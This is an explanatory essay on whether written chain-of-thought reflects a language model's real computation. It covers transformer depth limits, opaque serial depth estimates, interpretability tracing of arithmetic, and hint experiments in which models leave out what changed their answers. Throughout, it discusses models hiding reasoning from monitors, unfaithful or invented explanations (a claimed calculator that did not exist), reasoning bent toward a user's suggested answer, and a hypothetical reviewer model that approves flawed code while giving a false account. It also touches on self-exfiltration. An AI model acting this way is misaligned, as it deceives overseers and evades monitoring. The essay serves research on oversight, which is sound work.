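# Does making an AI work in written steps change the computation being overseen?

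## One pass or many steps: what is being compared

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it can answer straight away or write out intermediate steps first. The leading developers' flagship models now write steps by default. Doing so tends to improve accuracy on mathematics and logic, and it leaves a record that a person or another model can read. Developers check this record for mistakes and misbehaviour. How useful the record is depends on whether writing steps only makes visible the computation the model would have done anyway, or changes that computation.

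### How a model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each input token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all current models use the transformer, a design from 2017. Each of its layers performs two operations, as the textbook-style *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. The first, attention, moves information between positions. For each token, the layer computes how relevant that token and every earlier one are, and forms a weighted sum of information from their vectors. A small network then transforms the vector at each position separately. After each operation, the layer adds the result to the vector it started from, so the original information is kept. The next layer repeats the process with its own weights. The largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 48 layers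 and vectors of 1,600 numbers.

At the top of the stack, the vector at the last position, $y_t$, yields a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t) = \mathrm{softmax}(W y_t + b)$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_t$ are the tokens so far, and $W$ and $b$ are numbers that the model learned in training. The program takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. A forward pass is one run from the input through all the layers to a single new token.

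To write more than one token, the program runs in a loop. It adds the new token to the end of the text and feeds the whole sequence back in. If the model has just written "378", the next pass receives "378" as input, much as if the user had typed it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses this process as the starting point for measuring how much a model can do between one token and the next.

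Each step can draw on more than the text written so far, because attention also gives later positions access to vectors that the layers computed at earlier positions. But this information moves only upwards through the layers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a result formed in a late layer can get back to an early layer only as a written token. This limits how long a chain of reasoning can run without being written down.

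### Answers with and without steps

A one-pass answer is an answer with no written reasoning before it. The name is slightly imprecise, since an answer of several tokens takes several passes.

A researcher can request a one-pass answer by asking for the answer alone, or force one by writing the opening of the reply for the model and cutting the model off a few words later. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) tried both on 29 models in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*. One of their questions concerned dividing 10 by 2/3, and the correct answer was 3/2. When asked for the final answer without any working, a model explained that you multiply by the reciprocal and took 84 tokens to reach 3/2. When forced, the same model gave the wrong answer, "10 × 3/2", in 12 tokens. Even when the researchers forbade working "under any circumstances", the models ran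 past 16 tokens on a third of grade-school mathematics questions. In a sample of requested answers to competition mathematics, 68% of the long ones contained a real step towards the answer, against at most 1% of the short ones. So a requested one-pass answer may have been worked out in steps, and any comparison between the two modes has to rule that out.

A chain of thought is the text a model writes between the question and its final answer. Some models write one because the user asks them to think step by step. Others, called reasoning models, are trained specifically to work at length in text before they answer. In both cases, one model writes the whole chain, and at every token it has the question and all its earlier steps as input.

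Splitting a task into separate subtasks differs from having a model write a chain of thought. *Factored Cognition*, a primer from Ought, a research organisation that worked on the method, defines it as breaking a task into many small and mostly independent ones. One run of a model might receive only "what is 27 times 14?" and a second run only "add the digits of 378". The second run does not receive the original question, so it can work only from the number it is given. A model writing a chain of thought still has the original question as input and can answer from it directly, whatever the steps contain.

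Training can also take the steps into account. Process supervision rewards or corrects individual steps, while outcome supervision rewards only the final result, however the model reached it. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) illustrates the reasoning behind process supervision with the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers expected the telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, not because they had seen many similar telescopes succeed. Ought had in mind tasks such as forecasting a policy's effects over decades, where nobody can wait for the outcome before rewarding the model.

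### Three senses of "the same process"

A model asked to "multiply 27 by 14 and add the digits of the result" can work in steps, writing that the product is 378 and that 3 + 7 + 8 = 18. If it instead gives 18 in one pass, the output does not show how it got there.

The model may have gone through the same steps internally, with some middle layer representing 378 and later layers adding up the digits. Or it may have used a shortcut. Since 27 is a multiple of 9, so is the product, and the digits of a multiple of 9 always add up to a multiple of 9. The product has three digits, so its digits must add up to 9, 18 or 27. Of the 100 three-digit multiples of 9, 54 have a digit sum of 18, 45 have a digit sum of 9, and only 999 has a digit sum of 27. A model that guessed 18 on this basis would be right without ever computing the product.

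Researchers have found both kinds of route in real models. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys experiments on questions that require two linked facts. In some cases, early layers identify the linking fact and later layers use it. In others, the model skips the link and goes straight from the subject of the question to an answer that training has associated with it. The survey also covers work on arithmetic by Nikankin and colleagues (2025), who found a "bag of heuristics", many simple feature detectors acting together, rather than a single step-by-step method. A model like that would not fit either of the two stories about 27 times 14 very well.

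The loosest standard for saying that the one-pass answer and the stepwise answer come from the same process is that they give *the same answers on all inputs*. One correct answer is weak evidence even for this. If 14 is changed to 15, the product is 405, whose digits add up to 9, but the shortcut still gives 18. The product has three digits when the second number is between 4 and 37, and a constant answer of 18 is right for 18 of those 34 numbers, so a tester who tried only a few cases could easily miss the difference.

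A stricter standard requires both runs to produce the same intermediate results in the same order, here 378 and then 18. Agreement on every input does not guarantee this. For example, a program could look up its answers in a table that lists the digit sum of the product for each of the 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers. It would match the stepwise method on every such pair without producing 378 as an intermediate result.

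The third standard is *the same cause of the answer*. In the stepwise method, the answer is 18 because the product is 378, but a model might write 378 correctly while the shortcut, running in its layers at the same time, determines the answer. Pan and colleagues report a similar finding from Dutta and colleagues (2024), in which a model was computing an answer directly from the question alongside the written procedure. One test is to change the written 378 to 379 and let the model continue. If the model adds up the digits in the text, its answer becomes 19. If the answer stays at 18, something other than the altered number produced it, perhaps the shortcut or a second multiplication that the model never wrote down.

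| Route to the answer | Where the product appears | 27 × 14 | 27 × 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps, answer computed from them | In the text | 18 | 9 |
| The same steps inside the layers | In the layers only | 18 | 9 |
| Lookup in a table of digit sums | Nowhere | 18 | 9 |
| Guess from divisibility by 9 | Nowhere | 18 | 18 (wrong) |
| Written steps, answer from the guess | In the text, unused | 18 | 18 (wrong) |

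Whether two calculations have the "same intermediate results" depends on how finely one describes the work. One person might reach 378 as 270 + 108 and another as 280 + 98. Their steps are the same if described as "product, then digit sum", but different if the partial products count. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no precise rule captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which can be done by dividing and keeping the remainder or by subtracting repeatedly. Starting from 21 and 6, division gives the remainder 3 at once, while subtraction goes through 15 and 9 first. They think people can reasonably disagree about whether these are one algorithm or two, and that the answer can depend on what someone wants the algorithm for. Likewise,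 a claim that a language model "does the same steps internally" means little until someone specifies which steps, and at what level of detail.

### Why an overseer cares

Checking the lines "27 × 14 = 378" and "3 + 7 + 8 = 18" shows that the answer is right, no matter who wrote them or why. It also tests the procedure the model will use for 27 × 15, but only if the model computed its answer from the written digits. If the model guessed and the lines played no part in its answer, it may fail on the next question.

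This hardly matters for arithmetic, since anyone can verify the result directly, but it matters much more when the overseer cannot judge the result or is worried about what the model is trying to do. Korbak and colleagues recommend automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought and flag signs that it intends to misbehave. They note that misbehaving models have sometimes written phrases like "Let's hack" in their reasoning. OpenAI has said that this kind of monitoring helped it catch misaligned behaviour while training a new model (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). But a chain of thought is an incomplete record, and Korbak and colleagues warn that it could contain only harmless reasoning while the incriminating part stays in the model's layers.

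*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) separates three ways such monitoring can fail. The text may omit the information needed to predict what the model will do, it may contain that information in a form that is hard to follow, or it may be clear and the monitor may still draw the wrong conclusion. The paper treats omission as the most serious, because a chain of thought that adds nothing to the prompt cannot help a monitor. The steps for 27 times 14 add almost nothing, since anyone who knows the question can write them and they look the same whether or not the model used them.

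Checking the written steps is therefore evidence about the model only if the overseer knows how the steps relate to what the model does. An overseer vetting a particular stepwise answer needs to know how the steps relate to the computation in that run. A company that tests a model with written steps and then deploys it without them also needs the one-pass answers to come from a similar process.

There are broadly three views of what the written steps are. The first is that the model computes its answer by working through the text, so a reader sees at least part of the actual work. The second is that the steps report on a computation done in the model's layers, and that the report may be accurate, partial or invented afterwards. The third is that working in steps replaces the one-pass process with a different procedure, whose reliability an overseer has to establish separately.

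## The view that the written steps carry the computation

Korbak and colleagues give the best-known argument for treating a chain of thought as the model's actual computation. A model may reason in text out of habit, which they call a propensity, and further training could remove the habit. But they argue that on some tasks a model has to reason in text, because only a written token can take a result back to the bottom layer. A model with 26 layers can therefore pass a result through at most 26 layers before it has to write a token. Any longer chain of dependent operations has to go through the text, which the model uses as working memory.

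"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" describes an "externalized reasoning property": on sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can understand what it writes. The need for working memory follows from the architecture, while people's ability to understand the text depends on training, because models learn from human writing and so tend to use words the way people do.

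If the argument is right, a model cannot do the stepwise computation for a hard enough problem in one pass. A model that answers such a problem immediately must have remembered the answer, found a shortcut or guessed. The need for written steps would also help overseers. Korbak and colleagues think that many of the most severe harms, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control, would take a lot of planning, and that the model would have to do some of it in the text.

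### What written steps add

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems require, gives "a long chain of dependent operations" a precise meaning. A circuit is a network of simple operations, called gates, with no loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. A knockout tournament with 1,024 players has a size of 1,023 matches but a depth of only 10 rounds, because matches in the same round can be played at the same time. Other problems seem to need much more depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning a series of actions with uncertain outcomes. If some widely believed conjectures hold, no shallow circuit can do this in general.

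Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) shows that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in the class $\mathrm{TC}^0$, assuming that the precision of its numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length. These are the problems that shallow circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve, where "shallow" means that the depth stays constant however long the input gets. The limit arises because each layer processes all positions at once, which is also what makes transformers practical to train at scale. Merrill and Sabharwal expect similar limits for any architecture that is as easy to run in parallel.

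Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a transformer with $T$ written steps can compute anything that a circuit with $T$ gates can. In their construction, each token is the output of one gate. Attention fetches the gate's two inputs from the question or from earlier tokens, and the small network in the layer computes the output, which the model writes down. The written result re-enters at the bottom layer, so the next step can use the model's full depth again. This explains why Wei and colleagues (2022) found that models did no better when they wrote a row of dots in place of reasoning. The dots are the same whatever the model has worked out, so they cannot pass a result to later steps.

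One example is the task of reading a list of $n$ shuffles of five cups and saying whether the cups end up where they started. Li and colleagues showed that a number of written steps proportional to $n$ is enough. They also showed that no transformer of fixed depth can do it in one pass for every $n$, assuming that $\mathrm{TC}^0$ is smaller than $\mathrm{NC}^1$, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve in depth proportional to $\log n$. Nobody has proved this assumption. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that it is even open whether $\mathrm{TC}^0$ equals P, the class of all problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Few complexity theorists expect them to be equal, but if they were, shallow circuits could solve everything in P, and much of the argument that written steps are needed would fail.

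Part of the gap can be proved without relying on conjectures. Li and colleagues considered transformers that store every number with a fixed count of bits and round after each addition, as real hardware does. Without written steps, these can solve only problems in $\mathrm{AC}^0$, a class whose circuits have no majority gates. Mathematicians proved long ago that such circuits cannot tell whether a long string of bits contains an odd number of ones. A model can do this easily if it writes after each bit whether the count of ones so far is odd or even.

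Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved another gap without relying on any conjecture. Their task chains $L$ functions together, with each output determining where to look in the next function. A transformer with $L$ layers fails unless its width grows as a power of the prompt length. A small transformer with $L+1$ layers succeeds, and so does a single-layer one that writes steps. The result is a proof of principle and does not apply to models in use. It covers only $L$-layer models for which the number of attention heads, times the dimension of each head, times the bits of precision, is at most $n^{2^{-4L}}$, where $n$ is the prompt length. With one layer and a million tokens, that limit is about 2.4, while the same product for Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, is about 16,000.

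The number of written steps also matters. A number of steps proportional to $\log n$ adds almost nothing, because a circuit can try every chain that short in parallel. (Ten yes-or-no tokens can form only 1,024 sequences.) According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), also by Merrill and Sabharwal, a number of steps proportional to $n$ lets a transformer recognise all regular languages, a class of problems that includes the cups.

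There is also no point at which extra steps stop helping. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that for any reasonable step budget $r(n)$ of at least $n$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$\mathrm{CoT}(r(n)) \subsetneq \mathrm{CoT}(r(n)^{1+\varepsilon})$$

where $\mathrm{CoT}(r(n))$ is the set of yes-or-no problems that transformers can solve in about $r(n)$ steps. So some problems are solvable with $n^{1.01}$ steps but not with $n$. The proof starts from earlier results that ordinary computers and step-writing transformers can imitate each other at a moderate cost in time. Since computers with noticeably more time can solve strictly more problems, the same must hold for transformers with many more steps. That alone separates only $t$ steps from $t^9$. To narrow the gap, Le and colleagues padded the input with blank symbols, so that the same number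 of steps counts as a smaller budget relative to the input's length.

These theorems concern what some setting of the weights can do, which may not be what training finds. Li and colleagues therefore trained small transformers from scratch on the cups problem. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, no better than guessing among five positions. With steps, the models solved it. The steps might have helped only by giving the models more to learn from, so the researchers added a control group. They trained these models to predict the same intermediate arrangements but did not let them read their predictions back in, and these models did much worse than the ones that wrote steps. On adding numbers modulo 7, which a network can do in parallel, even shallow control models did well at moderate lengths. This is good evidence that feeding results back through text helps models solve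 serial problems. But the researchers designed the steps and trained each model on one task, so the results are weaker evidence about the text that a general-purpose model writes on its own.

### Measuring the unwritten part

A theorem about inputs of unlimited length does not say how much a particular model can do between one token and the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose opaque serial depth as a measure of this. They first define the depth of a network that computes a function $f_\theta$ with $S$ parameters:

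$$\mathrm{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \mathrm{Length}(P)$$

Here $C$ ranges over the circuits of size polynomial in $S$ that compute $f_\theta$, and $P$ ranges over the paths through $C$. The size limit rules out giant lookup tables, which would make any function look shallow. A gate may combine two numbers by an associative operation such as addition, or apply a piecewise smooth function to one number.

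To get from depth to opaque depth, they treat the whole run of a model as one large circuit and mark some of its nodes as interpretable. For an ordinary language model, these are the input tokens and every token it writes. Each interpretable node $u$ is then a function $f_\theta^u$ of the interpretable nodes before it, and the opaque serial depth is the largest of the individual depths:

$$\max_u\ \mathrm{Depth}(f_\theta^u)$$

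Finding the shallowest possible circuit is generally intractable, so in practice they take the circuit that the network's own code describes and count its longest path. This gives an upper bound. Their worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and then applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The depth is 2.
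- In the second, each neuron multiplies its four inputs by weights (1), adds the four products in pairs (2) and applies ReLU (1). The depth is 4.
- The output multiplies four values by weights (1) and adds them (2). The depth is 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. This bound can be far above the minimum, even for a network this small. With its weights fixed, the network computes a piecewise linear function of a single number, which the definition allows as one gate, so its true depth is 1. Real models have far too many inputs to be reduced to one gate this way, but nobody knows how much of their measured depth a more efficient circuit could remove.

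Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds by hand for the Gemma 3 family at each model's maximum input length. They also wrote a program that calculates bounds in seconds, but it misses some of the reductions made by hand, so its figures are about 28% higher.

| Model | Bound by hand | Bound by calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 | 11,268 |
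| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | 14,856 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the parameter count grows 27-fold but the depth grows only 2.6-fold. Wider layers and longer inputs add little depth, because doubling the length of a sum adds only one round of additions. For the 27B model, the part of the bound that depends on input length is 340 out of 11,662.

### Architectures that would remove the bottleneck

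The necessity argument holds for standard transformers, but a developer could build a different kind of model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare several designs by how their opaque depth grows with the number of layers $L$, the number of tokens $T$ and the length $D$ of the vectors. $O(\cdot)$ means "grows no faster than in proportion to".

| Architecture | What passes between steps | Opaque serial depth |
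|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Written tokens are the only way back down | $O(L(\log T + \log D))$ |
| Recurrent network | A hidden state, from each position to the next | $O((L + T)\log D)$ |
| Continuous latent thought | The final vector, fed back in place of a token | $O(L\,T_{\text{cot}}(\log T + \log D))$ |
| Unreadable long-term memory | Stored vectors, across separate queries | No bound in these terms |

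The difference is greatest for continuous latent thought, in which the model reasons for $T_{\text{cot}}$ steps without turning its vectors into words. A thousand such steps would multiply the opaque depth by a thousand, to nearly 12 million for a model the size of Gemma 3 27B.

Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, explain why developers might want to make this change. They compared written steps with latent thought and with looped transformers, which run the same layers several times before producing a token. The number of written steps a model needs grows with the size of the circuit, whereas the number of latent steps or loops grows only with its depth. In the tournament, a model writing one result per step would need 1,023 steps. A looped model large enough to handle all the matches in a round together could settle one round per loop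 and finish in 10 loops. However, because the program draws tokens at random, a model that writes steps can estimate how many solutions a problem has in cases where a deterministic latent model cannot feasibly count them. But for many reasoning problems the unreadable designs are faster, so text may not remain the only way to do long serial work.

### Deciding what counts as readable

Anyone who uses the definition has to decide for themselves which nodes are interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest either testing whether a node's content lets someone answer questions about the model's reasoning, or looking at what training optimised the node to do.

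*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turns the suggestion about training into a fixed rule. A node counts as readable if pre-training taught it to produce human-understandable material, developers have not since added outputs with no basis in that pre-training, and they have not trained the model to use its tokens as a code for some other kind of data. Ordinary later training does not change the classification, even if it turns the chain of thought into gibberish. The rule ignores such training so that a company can calculate a model's opaque serial depth before training it and take that into account when choosing an architecture.

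They also changed the circuits. A gate can be any function of two 32-bit values, and a circuit can have at most $10^{26}$ gates. Combined with some tighter accounting, this brings the bound for Gemma 3 1B down from 4,490 to 1,954. For a standard transformer with vectors of length $d$ and an input of $S$ tokens, they give an approximate formula:

$$L \cdot (4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17)$$

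Depth depends mostly on the number of layers, since doubling the length of the vectors adds only 4 per layer. Among open-weight models that reason in text, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000. Depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses per token. They calculate that depth will rise by about 22% a year if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year. The depths of the leading closed models are not public. OpenAI's chief scientist has said only that those of its frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

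Two open models stood out. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 12,200 of the depth comes from a repeated normalisation that works on 16 numbers at a time and has no learned parameters. Sheffield and colleagues accept that this cannot be hidden reasoning and call counting it a flaw in their definition. They are more concerned about Kimi-K3, which uses a kind of recurrence. This increases the depth moderately, because a circuit can evaluate the recurrence mostly in parallel even though the model normally runs it one token at a time.

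Opaque depth can depend heavily on which nodes count as readable. The clearest example is DiffusionGemma, a Google model that starts from a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 steps. Between steps it passes along both the current tokens and a vector for each position. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated that its opaque depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if those vectors count as unreadable, and 1.1 times if they count as readable. To find out which figure was fairer, they reduced the information in each vector to its eight most probable tokens, and the model did just as well on benchmarks. Keeping only tokens with a probability above 3% also did no harm, and most of the remaining tokens were guesses at the final wording at that position or nearby.

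Sheffield and colleagues nevertheless class DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model, because pre-training never gave those vectors a human meaning. They expect attempts to interpret such vectors to work less well as models grow. The test by Engels and colleagues is good evidence about this model, but a company can't use that evidence in a rule it applies before training. Engels and colleagues also warn that their result may not carry over to models with different training.

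Readable intermediate states also do not necessarily reveal the model's method. In DiffusionGemma, any token can change at any step and later words can influence earlier ones, so a reader could see every state and still not know how the model got from one to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for their measure, in which a node is a snapshot of part of the computation. If a model multiplies two numbers, writes "378", and then adds up the digits, a reader can see the product but not how the model multiplied. Chains of thought often do explain the method, since models imitate people who explain theirs, but the depth argument does not require them to.

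### How far the argument reaches

An upper bound on a model's depth limits how much it can do unseen. Showing that a model *must* write to do some task also requires a lower bound on the task's depth, and complexity theory has very few of those. The upper bounds also depend on how they are calculated. The count for Gemma 3 1B fell by more than half without any change to the model, and in the Gemma 4 family, Engels and colleagues report 21,235 for a 26-billion-parameter model but only 13,750 for a 31-billion one. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies that keep their architectures secret report depth as a multiple of a known model's, calculated in the same way. They also argue that errors of this size matter little when the change they fear is a thousandfold one.

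It is harder to say how much reasoning fits into several thousand operations. Most of them are additions inside long sums, so 11,662 operations amount to far fewer steps of thought. But even a few dozen layers can handle long problems. Two shuffles of the cups in a row amount to a single shuffle, so a transformer can combine them in pairs, as in the tournament, and reduce 1,024 shuffles to one in ten rounds. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves more generally that a transformer can recognise every regular language if its number of layers grows just with the logarithm of the input length. Such a transformer can also tell whether a path connects two points in a network, a problem that underlies much multistep reasoning. So the textbook example of a task that needs written steps could fit into one pass at ordinary lengths, if the model learned the method in training.

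The guarantee can also be weak when it applies. Suppose a task takes 50,000 dependent operations and the model is Gemma 3 27B. By the upper bound, five passes could be enough, and only the four tokens between them would have to carry intermediate results. The computation might not need the rest of a chain of thought thousands of tokens long. The best reply is that real networks often fall far short of the theoretical optimum, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues note, so a trained model may need the text much sooner than the bound suggests. The bound limits what is possible, and only testing models without written steps can show when they actually start to need them.

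Even text that the model depends on might not mean what it appears to mean. Korbak and colleagues concede that a model could use words in a private code, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that enough deliberate training would produce a code that monitors cannot detect. Their evidence that this has not happened by default comes from stress tests by Emmons and colleagues and by Deng and colleagues (both 2025). These researchers gave models tasks that required a chain of thought to do well, and looked for prompts that would let the models succeed while hiding what they were doing from a monitor. The models struggled to do both. This supports the view for the models tested, but the result depends on training and could change without any change in depth.

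Finally, the argument covers only work that has to happen in sequence. A single pass can do a great deal of work in parallel, none of which has to appear in the text. Sheffield and colleagues reply that the plans they worry about most, such as secretly running an unauthorised copy of a model, require developing a strategy and revising it, which is serial work. Korbak and colleagues are less sure. They think many of the most severe risks probably do require serial work, but they leave the question open and expect fewer tasks to require text as models get better at reasoning in their layers. Some harmful acts need hardly any reasoning. For example, a model reviewing code could detect a security flaw in one pass and approve the code anyway, and the architecture would not force it to mention the flaw in its written steps.

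## The view that the written steps are a report on a computation done elsewhere

On the view that written steps are a report, the model's layers make the decision, and the text is written alongside it or afterwards. The text may then describe the method a person would use, even if the model used another. For example, a model that detected a security flaw in some code but approved it anyway could still write several sentences about why the code looks safe, giving a false account of its decision.

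To test this, researchers have to study the computation separately from the text. They can look inside the network, or they can add something to the prompt that influences the model's answer and check whether the written steps mention it.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, adds two-digit numbers. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for part of the network. It has 30 million "features", most of them inactive at any moment, and many respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 6. For a given prompt, the researchers worked out which active features had strengthened which others and drew the result as a graph from the prompt to the answer.

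For "36+59=", the graph contained two routes running side by side:

- One route estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding a number near 57 feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which in turn feeds a feature for sums near 92.
- The other route finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a feature that works like an entry in an addition table, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5.

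The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The tens digit comes from the rough estimate, so this method never carries a 1.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model for 36+59 in one word and, after it answered 95, asked how it had got there. It wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before. They attributed the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by simulating the explanations in its training data, but it learned to add through whatever changes to its weights improved its predictions, and nothing forced its explanation to match its method.

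The explanation was partly right, since the addition-table feature does combine the 6 and the 9. It was wrong about where the tens digit came from.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, cite this case as evidence that chains of thought are unfaithful. However, the model answered 95 in one pass, without writing any steps, and explained its answer afterwards. The case shows that a model's explanation can differ from its computation, but if the model had written out the carrying first, it might have computed the answer from the written digits. Pan and colleagues report that Rai and Yao (2024) found neurons in another model, Llama-2, that hold partial results such as carried digits when the model does arithmetic in written steps.

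### What tracing can and cannot establish

Tracing can give good evidence that a model uses a particular feature, because researchers can change the feature in the original model and see whether the output changes. Lindsey and colleagues did this with a task that doesn't look like addition, predicting the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The same 6-plus-9 feature becomes active, because the volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal's founding ended in 9, and the model predicts 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

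The method is much worse at showing what a model does not do. The substitute network only approximates the original, and it takes the attention patterns as given. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying picture for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they warn that even those pictures capture a small fraction of what the model does. The model could therefore have been running a carrying process that the method missed.

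In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), Dalton could read the carry for each digit from the activations of Olmo-3-7B, an open model. If the model used that value, flipping it should change one digit of the answer in a predictable way. On 64 pairs of problems, one way of flipping it gave the predicted answer at most 12.5% of the time, and another never did. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, reports a similar failure. There seemed to be a "carry the one" variable in the middle layers, but in the test problems the carry always went together with the tens digit. The result disappeared on problems without that link.

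These failures could be due to the methods, as Dalton acknowledges. Other models may not add by the two routes found in Claude. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes separate circuits for each digit position. So there is fairly strong evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the sum and looks up the last digit, but the claim that it does no carrying at all is a guess.

Lindsey and colleagues also traced three chains of thought. In one, the model needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it working from the square root of 64, as its text suggested. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none, and the graph showed only a guess.

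In the third, the user claimed to have worked out the problem by hand and got 4. The model was going to multiply the cosine by 5, so it needed a cosine of 4/5, and it wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The steps led to whatever answer the user suggested. This is the best single piece of evidence for the report view, because the model wrote steps before the answer and the user's suggestion determined what they said. In the square root problem, by contrast, changing the suggestion did not change the result. The same model can therefore also write steps that help compute the answer, and a reader who saw only the text could not easily tell the two cases apart.

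### Hints that the model does not mention

Tracing is laborious and covers few prompts, so most of the evidence comes from an easier experiment. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one variant, they gave the correct option the same letter in every example question. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy on a set of tasks dropped by as much as 36%, and the models' explanations defended the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their main result, which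 was that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains that left the hint out were longer on average than the ones that mentioned it, so the models were not omitting it to save space.

In the 2023 experiment, some feature of the prompt changes the answer, and none of the chains of thought mentions it. This omission counts against the text because, if the question determined the text and the text alone determined the answer, anything that changed the answer would have to show up as some change in the text. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an essay that defends chains of thought on other grounds, describes the experiment as a test that this simple picture fails.

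Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, several of them released in late 2025 or early 2026. Each hint pointed to a wrong option. The models switched to it in 10,276 cases, and in 69.7% of those the chain acknowledged the hint. The rate ran from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with little relation to the size of the model. It also varied with the kind of hint:

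| What the prompt contains | Chains that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| A claim that the model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% |
| An answer key in formatting tags | 69.9% |
| The answer that an automated grader expects | 77.7% |
| An answer obtained through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

These percentages depend heavily on the judge. Young used a Claude model as the main judge, and a second system, which combined keyword rules with a panel of other models, put the overall rate at 82.6%. Under that system, the professor's opinion went from second-lowest to highest, at 97.3%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the figure from 2025, but Young suspects that blunter hints, a looser standard for acknowledgement and possibly an updated model explain the difference. These numbers are therefore not good evidence of a trend towards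 openness. Under either judge, models often leave out something that changed their answer.

Which text an overseer can read also matters. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

### What silence leaves open

A hint can change the answer without appearing in the text and still do its work through the text. For example, a model that has read the professor's opinion might write a one-sided argument for option B and then choose B because of that argument. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, tried to measure how much of a hint's influence takes this route. Let $x$ be the question, $x_h$ the question with the hint, $c$ the chain written without the hint, $c_h$ the chain written with it, and $p$ the probability of the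 hinted option. Then

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

both averaged over questions. The direct effect comes from showing the model the hint while keeping the old chain. For the indirect effect, the researchers removed the hint and gave the model the chain it had written under the hint's influence. Using only chains that their judge had classed as silent about the hint, they found an indirect effect in every combination of three small models and three datasets when the hint was the professor's opinion. It was sometimes larger than the direct one. With an answer key in the prompt, the direct effect mostly dominated.

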